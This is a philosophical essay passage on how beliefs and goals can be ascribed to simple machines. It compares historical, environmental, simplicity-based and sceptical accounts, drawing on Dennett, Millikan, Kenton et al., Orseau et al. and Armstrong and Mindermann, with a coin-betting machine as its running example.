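The view may also seem circular, since choosing an interpretation is something that agents do. If the observer is an agent only under an interpretation, someone must choose that interpretation too. The definitions avoid part of this problem, because an interpretation fits a machine whether or not anybody has thought of it, and an observer is needed only to single one out. The problem returns if people's beliefs also depend entirely on such choices, but as-if agency doesn't imply that they do, since people might meet further conditions that thermostats don't.

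McGregor and colleagues do not claim that all fitting attributions are equally good. They admit that their framework can't yet identify the better or more natural ones, and that it lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer may lie in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory and computing power. Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the observer's role, including studying all the possible choices together, scoring them numerically, and looking for biological reasons to treat some as more fundamental. Enactivists take the biological approach when they give an organism's self-maintenance priority over any other goal we might attribute to it.

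## The view that history or environment fixes the interpretation

A machine's internal dynamics can leave several interpretations open, but its makers, its past or its surroundings may settle which one is correct. Virgo and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they say we might discover that a device's designer intended a particular interpretation, or that evolution selected for one. McGregor and colleagues illustrate their approach with a theorist who studies a robot without necessarily knowing what its designer built it for, and who wants to find every attribution that fits. If the footnote is right, this theorist may be missing the fact that would show which attribution is correct.

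### Function from history

The difference machine's state k is the number of pluses minus the number of minuses. Its dynamics don't determine how biased its two coins are. Suppose two factories build identical copies of the machine. The first factory's customers need to tell a coin that gives a plus with probability 0.6 from one that gives a plus with probability 0.4. For the second factory's customers, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. In each case the two coins are equally common. If the designers' intentions fix the interpretation, then at k = 3 a copy from the first factory is 77% confident that it has the plus-favouring coin, and a copy from the second is 99.9% confident. On this view, someone who mixed up the two copies would be wrong about what each one believes, even if she predicted all their states correctly.

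This answer relies on the beliefs and intentions of designers, so it can't explain how anything comes to have beliefs at all. Many philosophers appeal instead to natural selection, which has no intentions. Their approach, teleosemantics, uses biological functions to explain what mental states are about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most of these philosophers hold that a thing's function is whatever selection favoured it, or its ancestors, for doing. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is their function. A heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state whose function is to track something can misrepresent it.

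Dretske required that, during selection, a state occur only when the condition it indicates was present. The state k = 3 can't meet this requirement, because the minus-favouring coin sometimes produces it too. Ruth Millikan requires only that the state and the condition occurred together often enough to benefit the system that uses the state. On her theory, k = 3 can mean that the plus-favouring coin is present.

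That content is true or false, with no degree of confidence. We could add one by asking how often the condition held when the machine's ancestors were in that state. In a world with equal numbers of 0.6 and 0.4 coins, the plus-favouring coin would have been present 77% of the times k was 3, which is also the belief that Bayes' rule gives.

History could fix goals as well. The machine that bets when k is 2 or more fits both a 0.6 coin with losses weighted 2.2 times as heavily as gains and a 0.9 coin with losses weighted 20 times as heavily. If its ancestors bet on 0.6 coins, and a lost bet took away 2.2 times as much food as a won bet brought in, the first description is correct. An engineer adapting the machine to a wager with half the loss would then know that it should bet at k = 1.

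### Which effect did selection favour?

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and this usually gets it a meal. Some state in its brain connects what it sees to the snap. Bergman suggests that this state could plausibly indicate a fly, food, or merely a small, dark, moving object.

Millikan looks at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed frogs, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. She concludes that the state means there is frog food. Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. A frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. It does respond to small, dark, moving things, so on her theory the state means that one of these is present. A frog that snaps at a passing pellet has made a mistake according to Millikan but not Neander. Neander's theory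 still allows for error, since a frog with brain damage may try to catch an experimenter's hand.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together. If all the small, dark, moving things around a frog are flies, snapping at flies is as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but they spread only because they pump.

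As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties were among the causes. The frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things. Many traits have a similar chain of effects. In Neander's example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases the animal's oxygen uptake and so lets it move to higher ground, where the pasture is richer. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that the content of simple states is indeterminate. David Papineau holds this about creatures whose psychology isn't divided into beliefs and desires.

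The betting machine's history raises the same problem. If all the plus-favouring coins its ancestors met had a bias of 0.6, selection could have favoured the machine for detecting 0.6 coins or just for detecting plus-favouring ones. The causal reply gives part of an answer, because the bias affected which machine survived. With 0.9 coins and the same stakes, a machine that bet from k = 1 would have done better. But any bias between about 0.60 and 0.69 would have favoured the machine that waits for k = 2. To get exactly 0.6, we have to include a fact about the ancestral coins that made no difference to which machine won.

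People can disagree about a creature's goals even when they agree on its history. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy this, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies the brain state means there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski thinks the kimu see and want red, because they would eagerly approach a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Neander's theory also gives the state the content "red". The two theories differ over which part of the history counts, so more historical evidence wouldn't decide between them.

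### A copy with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles created Swampman, a being physically identical to Davidson at that moment. Davidson's friends would notice no difference when talking to Swampman. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped him, so according to teleosemantics he has no beliefs or desires. By the same reasoning, a copy of the betting machine that lightning happened to assemble from scrap metal would have no beliefs or desires either, even though it would meet Biehl and Virgo's two conditions as well as any factory-built copy.

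PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* names indeterminate functions as the main objection to teleosemantics, but the Swampman case may deter more people. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers with naturalistic views, in which this case was the main reason they had not adopted the theory.

Dretske replied with a case in which a storm in a junkyard creates a replica of his old car. The needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. We may want to call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to measure fuel, so it hasn't malfunctioned. If we should give up the intuition that the gauge is broken, perhaps we should also give up the intuition that Swampman has beliefs. Millikan and Neander argue that intuitions about such cases can't refute a theory of what beliefs really are. A liquid that looks and tastes like water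 isn't water if it has a different chemical composition, no matter how many people would call it water.

These replies are easier to accept for a machine than for a person. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that looks like a state with content. Nothing similar forces us to attribute content to the machine made by lightning. Still, that machine will place the same bets as its factory-built twin in every situation. Once we know how a machine works, the content that history adds doesn't help us predict its behavior, though it may show what the machine is supposed to do.

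### What would have changed the policy

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Their definition depends on what the system would have done in a different world, not on its past. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

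Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice, and with probability 1/4 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. The test for agency works as follows:

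1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.
2. Change one mechanism, keep the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts choosing left. It also does so if it now slips more often than not.
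3. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, by cutting off each variable's further effects. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the chance of slipping, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to the cheese remains.
4. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should stop responding to where the cheese is. When it does, the test classifies the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

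Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every change and that they break ties in a fixed order.

The test excludes some trivial goals. A system indifferent to everything would have no reason to adapt, and neither would one whose only goal was to output whatever it outputs. But the test identifies what the mouse pursues without measuring how much the mouse values it, so a mouse that values the cheese at ten units passes in the same way as one that values it at one.

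It reveals less about beliefs, because it assumes the mouse becomes aware of each change. Before any change, choosing right is optimal whenever the mouse thinks it will probably go where it chooses and the cheese is probably on the right. Its choice doesn't show whether it thinks the probability that the cheese is on the right is 0.6 or 0.9. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) extends the idea by recovering probabilities from how a policy adapts to many different changes.

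A finished device often can't adapt. If somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would work as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the replacement would probably have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Likewise, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because nothing changes the policy once training ends. Biehl and Virgo mention this as a difference from their own definition, which considers only the finished machine.

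On its own, the betting machine fails the test because it bets from k = 2 whatever the coins are like. The machine and its factory pass together if the factory would have built a machine that bets from k = 1 after learning that the coins had a bias of 0.9. The goal of winning bets then belongs to the combined system, and the test doesn't show whether the machine keeps that goal after it leaves the factory. Swampman passes without any creation process, because he would change his plans if somebody told him that his actions now had different consequences.

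### How the variables affect the answer

The test begins with a list of variables, and the agents it identifies depend on which variables are listed. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct.

| Variables in the model | What the test classifies as the decision | What the test classifies as the goal |
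|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | The blueprint | A correct reading |
| Thermometer, correctness | The thermometer | A correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | The blueprint | A particular kind of thermometer |

The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In one form of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor that wants to follow the critic's advice and a critic that wants its advice to be accurate, while a coarser model contains only one.

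Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame. They don't regard the thermometer results as contradictory, because the thermometer's mechanism is the way it depends on the blueprint in the first model and the kind of thermometer that gets built in the second. They also restrict the choice of variables. A modeller must know how to measure and change each variable, its possible values must cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable may logically exclude a value of another.

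All three thermometer models can satisfy these rules, so the observer still has a choice, though a narrower one than in a POMDP interpretation, where the hidden state need not exist. Here she chooses among real quantities that she can manipulate, and experiments then determine which of them are decisions and goals.

### Taking the model from the actual environment

Under the free energy principle, the model attributed to a system is derived from the world around it. Virgo and colleagues compared the principle, as it stood in 2021, with their own definition, and they call their observations preliminary. The principle divides a physical process into external, sensory, active and internal states. To compare beliefs alone, Virgo and colleagues leave out the active states, through which the system affects the world. In the version they use, the external states influence the internal states only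 through the sensory ones. The whole process must also have a stationary distribution, so the probabilities of its joint states don't change over time.

Let η be an external state, s a sensory state and μ an internal state. The stationary distribution p supplies both the model and the beliefs:

1. The model is φ(s | η) = p(s | η), the actual probability of each sensory state given the external state.
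2. To interpret μ, find the sensory state for which the average internal state is μ.
3. Find the average external state for that sensory state, and call it σ(μ).
4. The belief assigned to μ is a normal distribution centred on σ(μ). Its spread also comes from the actual probabilities.

Suppose that when a gauge's sensor produces 20 millivolts, the average position of its needle is 5 and the average outside temperature is 12 °C. A needle at 5 then represents a belief centred on 12 °C. The observer doesn't choose any of these numbers.

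It is still an open question whether the model should predict internal states, since one version of the principle includes them and an earlier version includes only sensory states. The model φ also doesn't specify how the external state changes, so it can't by itself show whether the system is learning a fixed fact or tracking a changing one.

This recipe doesn't apply directly to the difference machine, because with a biased coin k tends to drift away from zero and never settles into a stationary distribution. We can use a similar recipe if we reset the machine after every hundred flips and draw a new coin. We then count how often each coin is present when k is 3. This is the calculation we made for the machine's ancestors, with present frequencies in place of past ones.

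### One machine in two environments

The two calculations differ if somebody moves the machine. Suppose a copy built for 0.6 and 0.4 coins goes to a casino that uses 0.9 and 0.1 coins. At k = 3, it is 77% confident according to its history and 99.9% confident according to its environment. If the move happens while k is 3, the environmental account implies that the machine's confidence jumps without any input or internal change, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow.

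The environmental account allows for false beliefs. In the first environment, the machine favours the wrong coin on 23% of the occasions when k is 3. But the account doesn't allow for a false model, so we can't say that the machine does badly in the casino because it treats strongly biased coins as weakly biased ones. We often explain the mistakes of people and animals this way when they learned in one place and act in another.

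A defender could treat both places, and the journeys between them, as one larger environment, so that the machine had a single model covering all the coins it meets. However, the true model may not fit the machine. The difference machine's beliefs can follow Bayes' rule only if its two coins are mirror images of each other, and the larger environment has four coins with two different strengths of bias. Even a single place with coins of 0.9 and 0.4 would fail this requirement. With the true model of that place, the only consistent interpretations make the machine permanently certain which coin it has. This doesn't refute the free energy principle, which requires only approximate inference. Virgo and colleagues don't know whether the beliefs that principle describes obey a consistency condition of their own.

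Biehl and Virgo suggest a weaker rule that may capture an important idea behind the principle: the best model is the one closest to the true environment. We could apply this rule only to models that already fit the machine. If the 0.9 and 0.4 coins are equally common, the mirror-image pair with the smallest squared error is 0.75 and 0.25. This model is wrong about each coin by 0.15, so the machine can now have a false model. Moving the machine would still change its beliefs, unless the environment that counts is the one it was built or selected for, in which case its history fixes the interpretation. They also mention more recent work, in a setting close to the original free energy principle, that lets the model differ from the environment. This allows any false model, but then the environment no longer determines which model to attribute.

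## The view that the simplest or most predictive interpretation is the right one

On one view, the simplicity and predictive power of the interpretations that fit a machine determine which beliefs and goals it really has. An observer can compare these interpretations even if she knows nothing about the machine's past or surroundings. They differ in how many numbers are needed to specify them, and in whether they help her predict the machine or only restate what she already knew.

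Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends a view of this kind. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but thinks we can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by checking how well the stance predicts. If the stance predicts a system's behavior reliably and in detail, he considers the system a believer in the fullest sense.

Dennett also gives rules for choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute. We attribute the beliefs the system ought to have, which are mostly truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience. We also attribute the desires it ought to have, which for people start with things like survival, food and comfort. We assume perfect rationality at first and lower the standard where necessary. Unlike Biehl and Virgo's two conditions, these rules depend partly on the system's actual surroundings.

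The intentional stance works on chess computers and clams. An electrician once used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning, saying that lightning "wants" to find the best way to ground. We therefore need to know when the beliefs and goals that the stance ascribes are real.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers with an example about printed dots. A picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. A printer then changes some dots at random. We could send somebody the exact picture by listing all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the stripes and listing the exceptions. The list of exceptions takes about 70 bits if nine dots are wrong, about 725 if 225 are wrong, and about 895 if half are wrong. In the last case, describing the stripes and the number of exceptions uses up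 the small saving.

Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it in full, whether or not anybody can find that description. Beliefs are real in the same way, because attributing them to people describes their behavior briefly and fairly accurately. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage from the 1981 essay in which an Earthling predicts an event from people's beliefs and desires, while a Martian follows every physical step leading to it. The prediction would seem miraculous to anyone who lacked the intentional stance. Dennett's explanation is that such patterns persist through many physical variations that might as well be random.

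Two patterns in the same data can be equally real. One observer might describe a noisy picture as one pattern with a list of exceptions, while another describes it as a different pattern with a different list of the same length. Dennett accepts that two systems of belief attribution could likewise differ substantially, even in some of their predictions, with no deeper fact to establish which one describes the person's real beliefs.

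His examples involve noise, but consistent POMDP interpretations have no exceptions to list. The 0.6 and 0.9 interpretations of the betting machine both predict every output correctly, so we can choose between them only by their length.

### Lewis's constraints

The philosopher David Lewis was more optimistic about finding a single answer. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis proposed several constraints, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should be the ones he ought to have, given his life history. If somebody proved that two very different interpretations satisfied every constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

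David Lewis later added another constraint on interpretation. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that fit with behaviour could never be enough, because perverse attributions can fit equally well. He thought we should also prefer contents that involve natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. For example, someone who acts to stay alive probably wants a long life, rather than a long life if she wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if she was.

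Naturalness counts against the self-copy interpretation, because the goal of outputting whatever the machine outputs may not correspond to any natural property. But it doesn't favor an interpretation about a coin with a bias of 0.6 over one about a coin with a bias of 0.9, since both are equally natural, and the same is presumably true of interpretations about a disease and a coin.

### Counting the bits

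To apply Dennett's test to a machine, suppose we already have a general program for solving POMDPs. An interpretation's length is the number of bits we must add to the program for it to reproduce the machine's outputs. These bits must specify the hidden states, the model, the reward, the starting belief and a rule for breaking ties. We can compare this length with the length of a table listing the machine's next states and outputs.

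Several of the trivial interpretations do badly:

- The self-copy interpretation contains the machine's whole update rule and output rule, plus a fixed number of bits to say how to use them. It therefore saves nothing.
- A constant reward makes every action equally good, so the rule for breaking ties has to specify the output for every belief. This costs as much as the output rule itself.
- An idle fact, such as whether a distant planet has life, needs extra bits and doesn't help to predict any output.
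- If we interpret the difference machine as certain of its coin, a minus at k = 3 is subjectively impossible. The interpretation then doesn't tell us what the machine will do next, whereas a bias of 0.75 does.

Sondik's POMDP seems very successful by comparison. It needs 13 numbers (eight probabilities, four rewards and a discount factor). A table that tracked the machine's state to the nearest thousandth would need 3,003 entries and would still be approximate.

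But we can describe the machine with Biehl and Virgo's four update formulas and a switch point instead of a table. Each formula contains four numbers, one of which is redundant because multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same amount doesn't change its value. That leaves three numbers for each formula and one for the switch point, or 13 in total, the same as for the POMDP. The POMDP saves space only if we need the switch point to many decimal places, because we can calculate them from the POMDP instead of storing them. It would save much more in a problem whose optimal policy switched between actions thousands of times.

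Length also doesn't distinguish between the betting machine's two descriptions, with biases of 0.6 and 0.9, because each takes only a few digits. Which bias is shortest to write may even depend on the notation. In decimal, 0.6 and 0.9 are shorter than 0.75, but in binary 0.75 is 0.11, while 0.6 and 0.9 go on forever. Since the two descriptions differ on what the machine should do if the loss is halved, it would be strange if our notation determined which one was right.

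Rohin Shah raises a related problem in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). The intentional stance may predict a system well in every situation we have observed, but arguments about AI risk concern what it will do in new situations. jbkjr replies that we can require the attributed beliefs and goals to predict behavior in new situations too, though we then need further assumptions about how the system works.

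### Why the mechanical description always keeps up

A more general difficulty arises if we measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose an interpretation takes n bits and the program for solving POMDPs takes s bits. Together they form a program of about n + s bits that reproduces the machine's outputs. The shortest mechanical description is the shortest program of any kind that does this, so its length is at most about n + s bits. An interpretation can therefore be shorter than the best mechanical description by at most about s bits, and s is the same for every machine.

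This also keeps the self-copy interpretation viable. If we build it from the shortest mechanical description, it is no shorter than that description, but it is only a fixed number of bits longer than the best interpretation.

A different programming language would give different lengths. The lengths of anything in two languages differ by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to translate one language into the other, but this constant can be very large. We could use Lewis's idea of naturalness to choose a language, by requiring that its basic terms stand for natural properties. But we would then need a view about which properties are natural, and we can't get that from the machine.

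Others have tried to make Dennett's idea more exact. Martínez and a colleague derive a test for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) considers how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a particular pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. We could apply this to the interpretation map for a POMDP, but the self-copy interpretation would then do very well, because under its map state m just represents certainty about m. A short map is therefore not enough unless we also penalize complexity in the hidden world and the reward.

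### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs directly, or as an agent, whose outputs are roughly the best ones for some goal. An observer gives each kind of description a prior probability of one half and then updates on the system's behaviour:

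P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for devices. Each average uses prior weights, which can favour simpler descriptions. For example, a device that takes ℓ bits to describe can have a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from two facts, its last move and what is in the cell ahead. These facts have 24 combinations, and a device can assign any of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and usually takes a shortest route, but sometimes makes a mistake. The observer doesn't know how often either kind of system departs from its rule, so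 it averages over the possible rates.

The next table gives each result as the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves. Lower values are better, and one unit is about 1.44 bits.

| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
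| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon was nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still counted as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions explained the moves even less well. Switching balloons counted as an agent's behaviour only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation.

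Dennett's full list of 100 moves, each with four possibilities, has a length of 138.6. Both descriptions of the random triangle are longer than that, so neither captures a real pattern, even though the method gives the device description a probability of 0.92. The method can't reject both kinds of description because it only compares them with each other.

### Which goals are allowed?

McGregor and colleagues say their specification theorem poses a challenge for this approach. Every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment, so no deterministic behaviour can show that a system isn't an agent. The results on the grid depend on which goals the observer allows and how much weight she gives them.

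Suppose we add a fifth goal, tracing the exact circular route that the triangle took, and give all five goals equal weight. All 25 moves are optimal for this goal. Averaged over the possible error rates, their probability is 1/26, and the goal has a weight of 1/5, so A is at least 1/130. The negative log probability for an agent, −ln A, falls from 37.5 to less than 4.9, well below the 18.0 for a device. The odds are now about 500,000 to 1 in favor of counting the triangle running in circles as an agent.

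One reply is that such a specific goal should have less weight. To restore the original result, its weight must be below about one in 2.5 million, which corresponds to a description longer than 21 bits. Whether the goal takes that many bits to describe depends on the language used. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

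They also recognise that an ideal measure of simplicity gives agents little advantage, since a device can contain the program that interprets all agents. They suggest counting computing time as well as program length. For example, a go-playing network's goal of winning is easy to state, but describing the network directly requires a huge list of weights. A short program that found good moves by searching through all possible games would be far too slow.

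Counting time creates a new problem. If the observer penalizes devices for computation time but doesn't penalize agents for the time needed to work out the best action, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by squaring the weight of each goal, which in effect doubles the length of its description. They offer this as an example, and a different correction could give different results.

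Their experiments also do little to address the ambiguity of beliefs. The observer knows the grid and assumes that the triangle knows it too, so she only has to infer the goal.

### When the agent may be irrational

The problem is harder if the agent makes systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows a person's environment and what the person would do in every situation, and who wants to find out what the person values. They represent the person as a planner and a reward. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, is a function that turns any reward into a policy. A planner and a reward fit the person if the planner turns that reward into the person's actual policy.

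Any reward can be part of a fitting pair, because some planner produces the same policy whatever the reward is. The usual remedy would be to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that always produces the actual policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
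- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The argument resembles the one about mechanical descriptions:

1. Take the shortest program for any fitting pair, including the one that gives the person's real values.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The result is the person's policy.
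3. Add another short instruction that builds one of the absurd pairs from the policy.

An absurd pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than any other fitting pair, if the programming language can express these operations briefly. Counting computing time doesn't solve the problem, because the planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

Simplicity isn't enough to determine even whether a person likes or dislikes something. Given any planner and reward function that together fit the person's behavior, we can reverse the sign of the reward and use a planner that reverses it back before planning. The new pair fits equally well and its description is almost as short, but we would attribute the opposite values to the person.

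These results show that the absurd pairs are about as short as the true one, but they don't show that the true one is longer. If the shortest way to compute what people do is to start with their values and biases, the reasonable pair could be equally short. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this, but they state their claim as a conjecture. A reasonable pair must specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also separate mistakes from preferences, and people disagree about that across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that the pair contains information the policy doesn't.

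They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Observing behaviour can't supply these assumptions, however many situations the observer considers.

Looking inside the agent might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. If we found that her calculation used the cards and not Bob's behaviour, we could infer that she wanted the money. But this works only if we know that the variable called "cards" represents cards, which is again a question of interpretation.

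### What changes if the machine must be optimal

Biehl and Virgo's definition already assumes that the machine's outputs are optimal for the attributed reward, which is a strong normative assumption. In a known environment, this rules out interpreting the machine as taking the worst action for its reward. It also rules out reversing the sign of a reward if the machine's outputs are strictly better than the alternatives under that reward.

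The other two absurd pairs, which correspond to the constant reward and the self-copy reward, are not ruled out. Armstrong and Mindermann note in passing that neither involves any regret, meaning that no other policy would get more reward.

Moreover, the environment isn't known here, because the observer also chooses the hidden world. This lets her reverse the goal without making the machine irrational. Suppose the box wants its bets to be wrong, and believes in a world where the side that is behind tends to catch up:

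1. The hidden state is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, and the box is always certain of it.
2. If this number is zero or more, the next flip lands tails with probability 3/4. Otherwise it lands heads with probability 3/4.
3. A wrong bet earns one unit and a correct bet earns nothing.

The belief condition holds because the box's counters track the hidden number exactly. The action condition also holds. The box bets on heads when heads is ahead or level and on tails when tails is ahead, and in both cases it is wrong with probability 3/4. A bet has no later consequences, so these bets are optimal.

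This interpretation copies the difference between the box's counters into the hidden world, but this takes very few bits because the machine is so simple. Like the two-coin interpretation, it needs one probability, and it is about as short. An observer who watched real coins could reject this interpretation's model of the flips, but she would be learning about the coins, not the box.

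## The view that ambiguity empties the ascription, and what all interpretations share

If the box can be interpreted equally well as wanting its bets to be right or wanting them to be wrong, a sceptic may doubt that it wants anything. The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. Every deterministic machine has a consistent interpretation, and so do some machines that move at random.
2. The interpretations of a single machine disagree about what it expects and what it wants.
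3. The machine's dynamics don't favour any of these interpretations over the others.
4. The fact that a machine has an interpretation is therefore no reason to credit it with any particular belief or goal, or to call it an agent.

The argument combines two complaints, that interpretations are too easy to come by and that they are too ambiguous. If every machine had exactly one interpretation, only the first complaint would apply. A doorstop would then have a definite but trivial belief.

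McGregor and colleagues accept that interpretations are easy to find. Their theorems show that descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals are not limited to a special subset of systems, as one might expect them to be. Philosophers who tie belief to interpretation face the same objection. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that thermometers may have beliefs if being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one. The usual response is to add a condition, such as Dennett's requirement that the interpretation explain the system better than a physical description does.

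Rohin Shah has made a similar argument about utility functions. If a utility function assigns 1 to every complete history in which a system does exactly what it would do anyway, and 0 to every other history, then the system maximises utility whatever it does, even if it is a robot that only twitches. The self-copy interpretation similarly rewards a machine at each step for doing what it would do anyway.

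### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

An older version of the argument concerns computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. If having a mind were a matter of implementing the right automaton, a rock would have one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for automata without inputs:

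1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B. In seven one-minute steps it goes through ABABABA.
3. Let "A" stand for all the physical states that the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and let "B" stand for those in the other three.
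4. Under this labelling, the rock moves between A and B exactly as the automaton does.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word processor, and concluded that computational descriptions are relative to an observer.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must also get the counterfactuals right. The rock would have to move from state A to state B however it got into A. Putnam's labels fit only the rock's conditions between 12:00 and 12:07, and a knock at 12:03 could have put it in a condition with no label. The automaton may also have rules for states it didn't visit, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. *Computation, implementation, cognition* says that the rock implements only a single run.

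Chalmers then shows that the counterfactual requirement is weaker than it looks. Any system that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set implements every automaton without inputs. Inputs make the requirement harder to meet, because the next state must be right for each input that could have arrived. But a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs still implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. For example, suppose one automaton always outputs zero, and another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero regardless. A simple device that always outputs zero implements both if it has a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, so he uses automata whose states have several parts and requires each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system.

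### Why the reply doesn't help here

Biehl and Virgo's definition already includes the counterfactuals, because its belief condition applies to every possible transition, including those that never happen.

This rules out some interpretations. Suppose the difference machine starts at k = 0 and receives ten pluses. If only this run counted, we could interpret the machine as learning an unknown bias from a flat prior, because each state it visits would match a different number of pluses. The full dynamics rule out this interpretation, because a plus and a minus cancel in this machine but not in such a learner.

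*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. The weaker version is that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. Bishop uses this to argue that no functional account can explain conscious experience. Ascribing beliefs to a machine based on a single run would leave even more interpretations to choose from.

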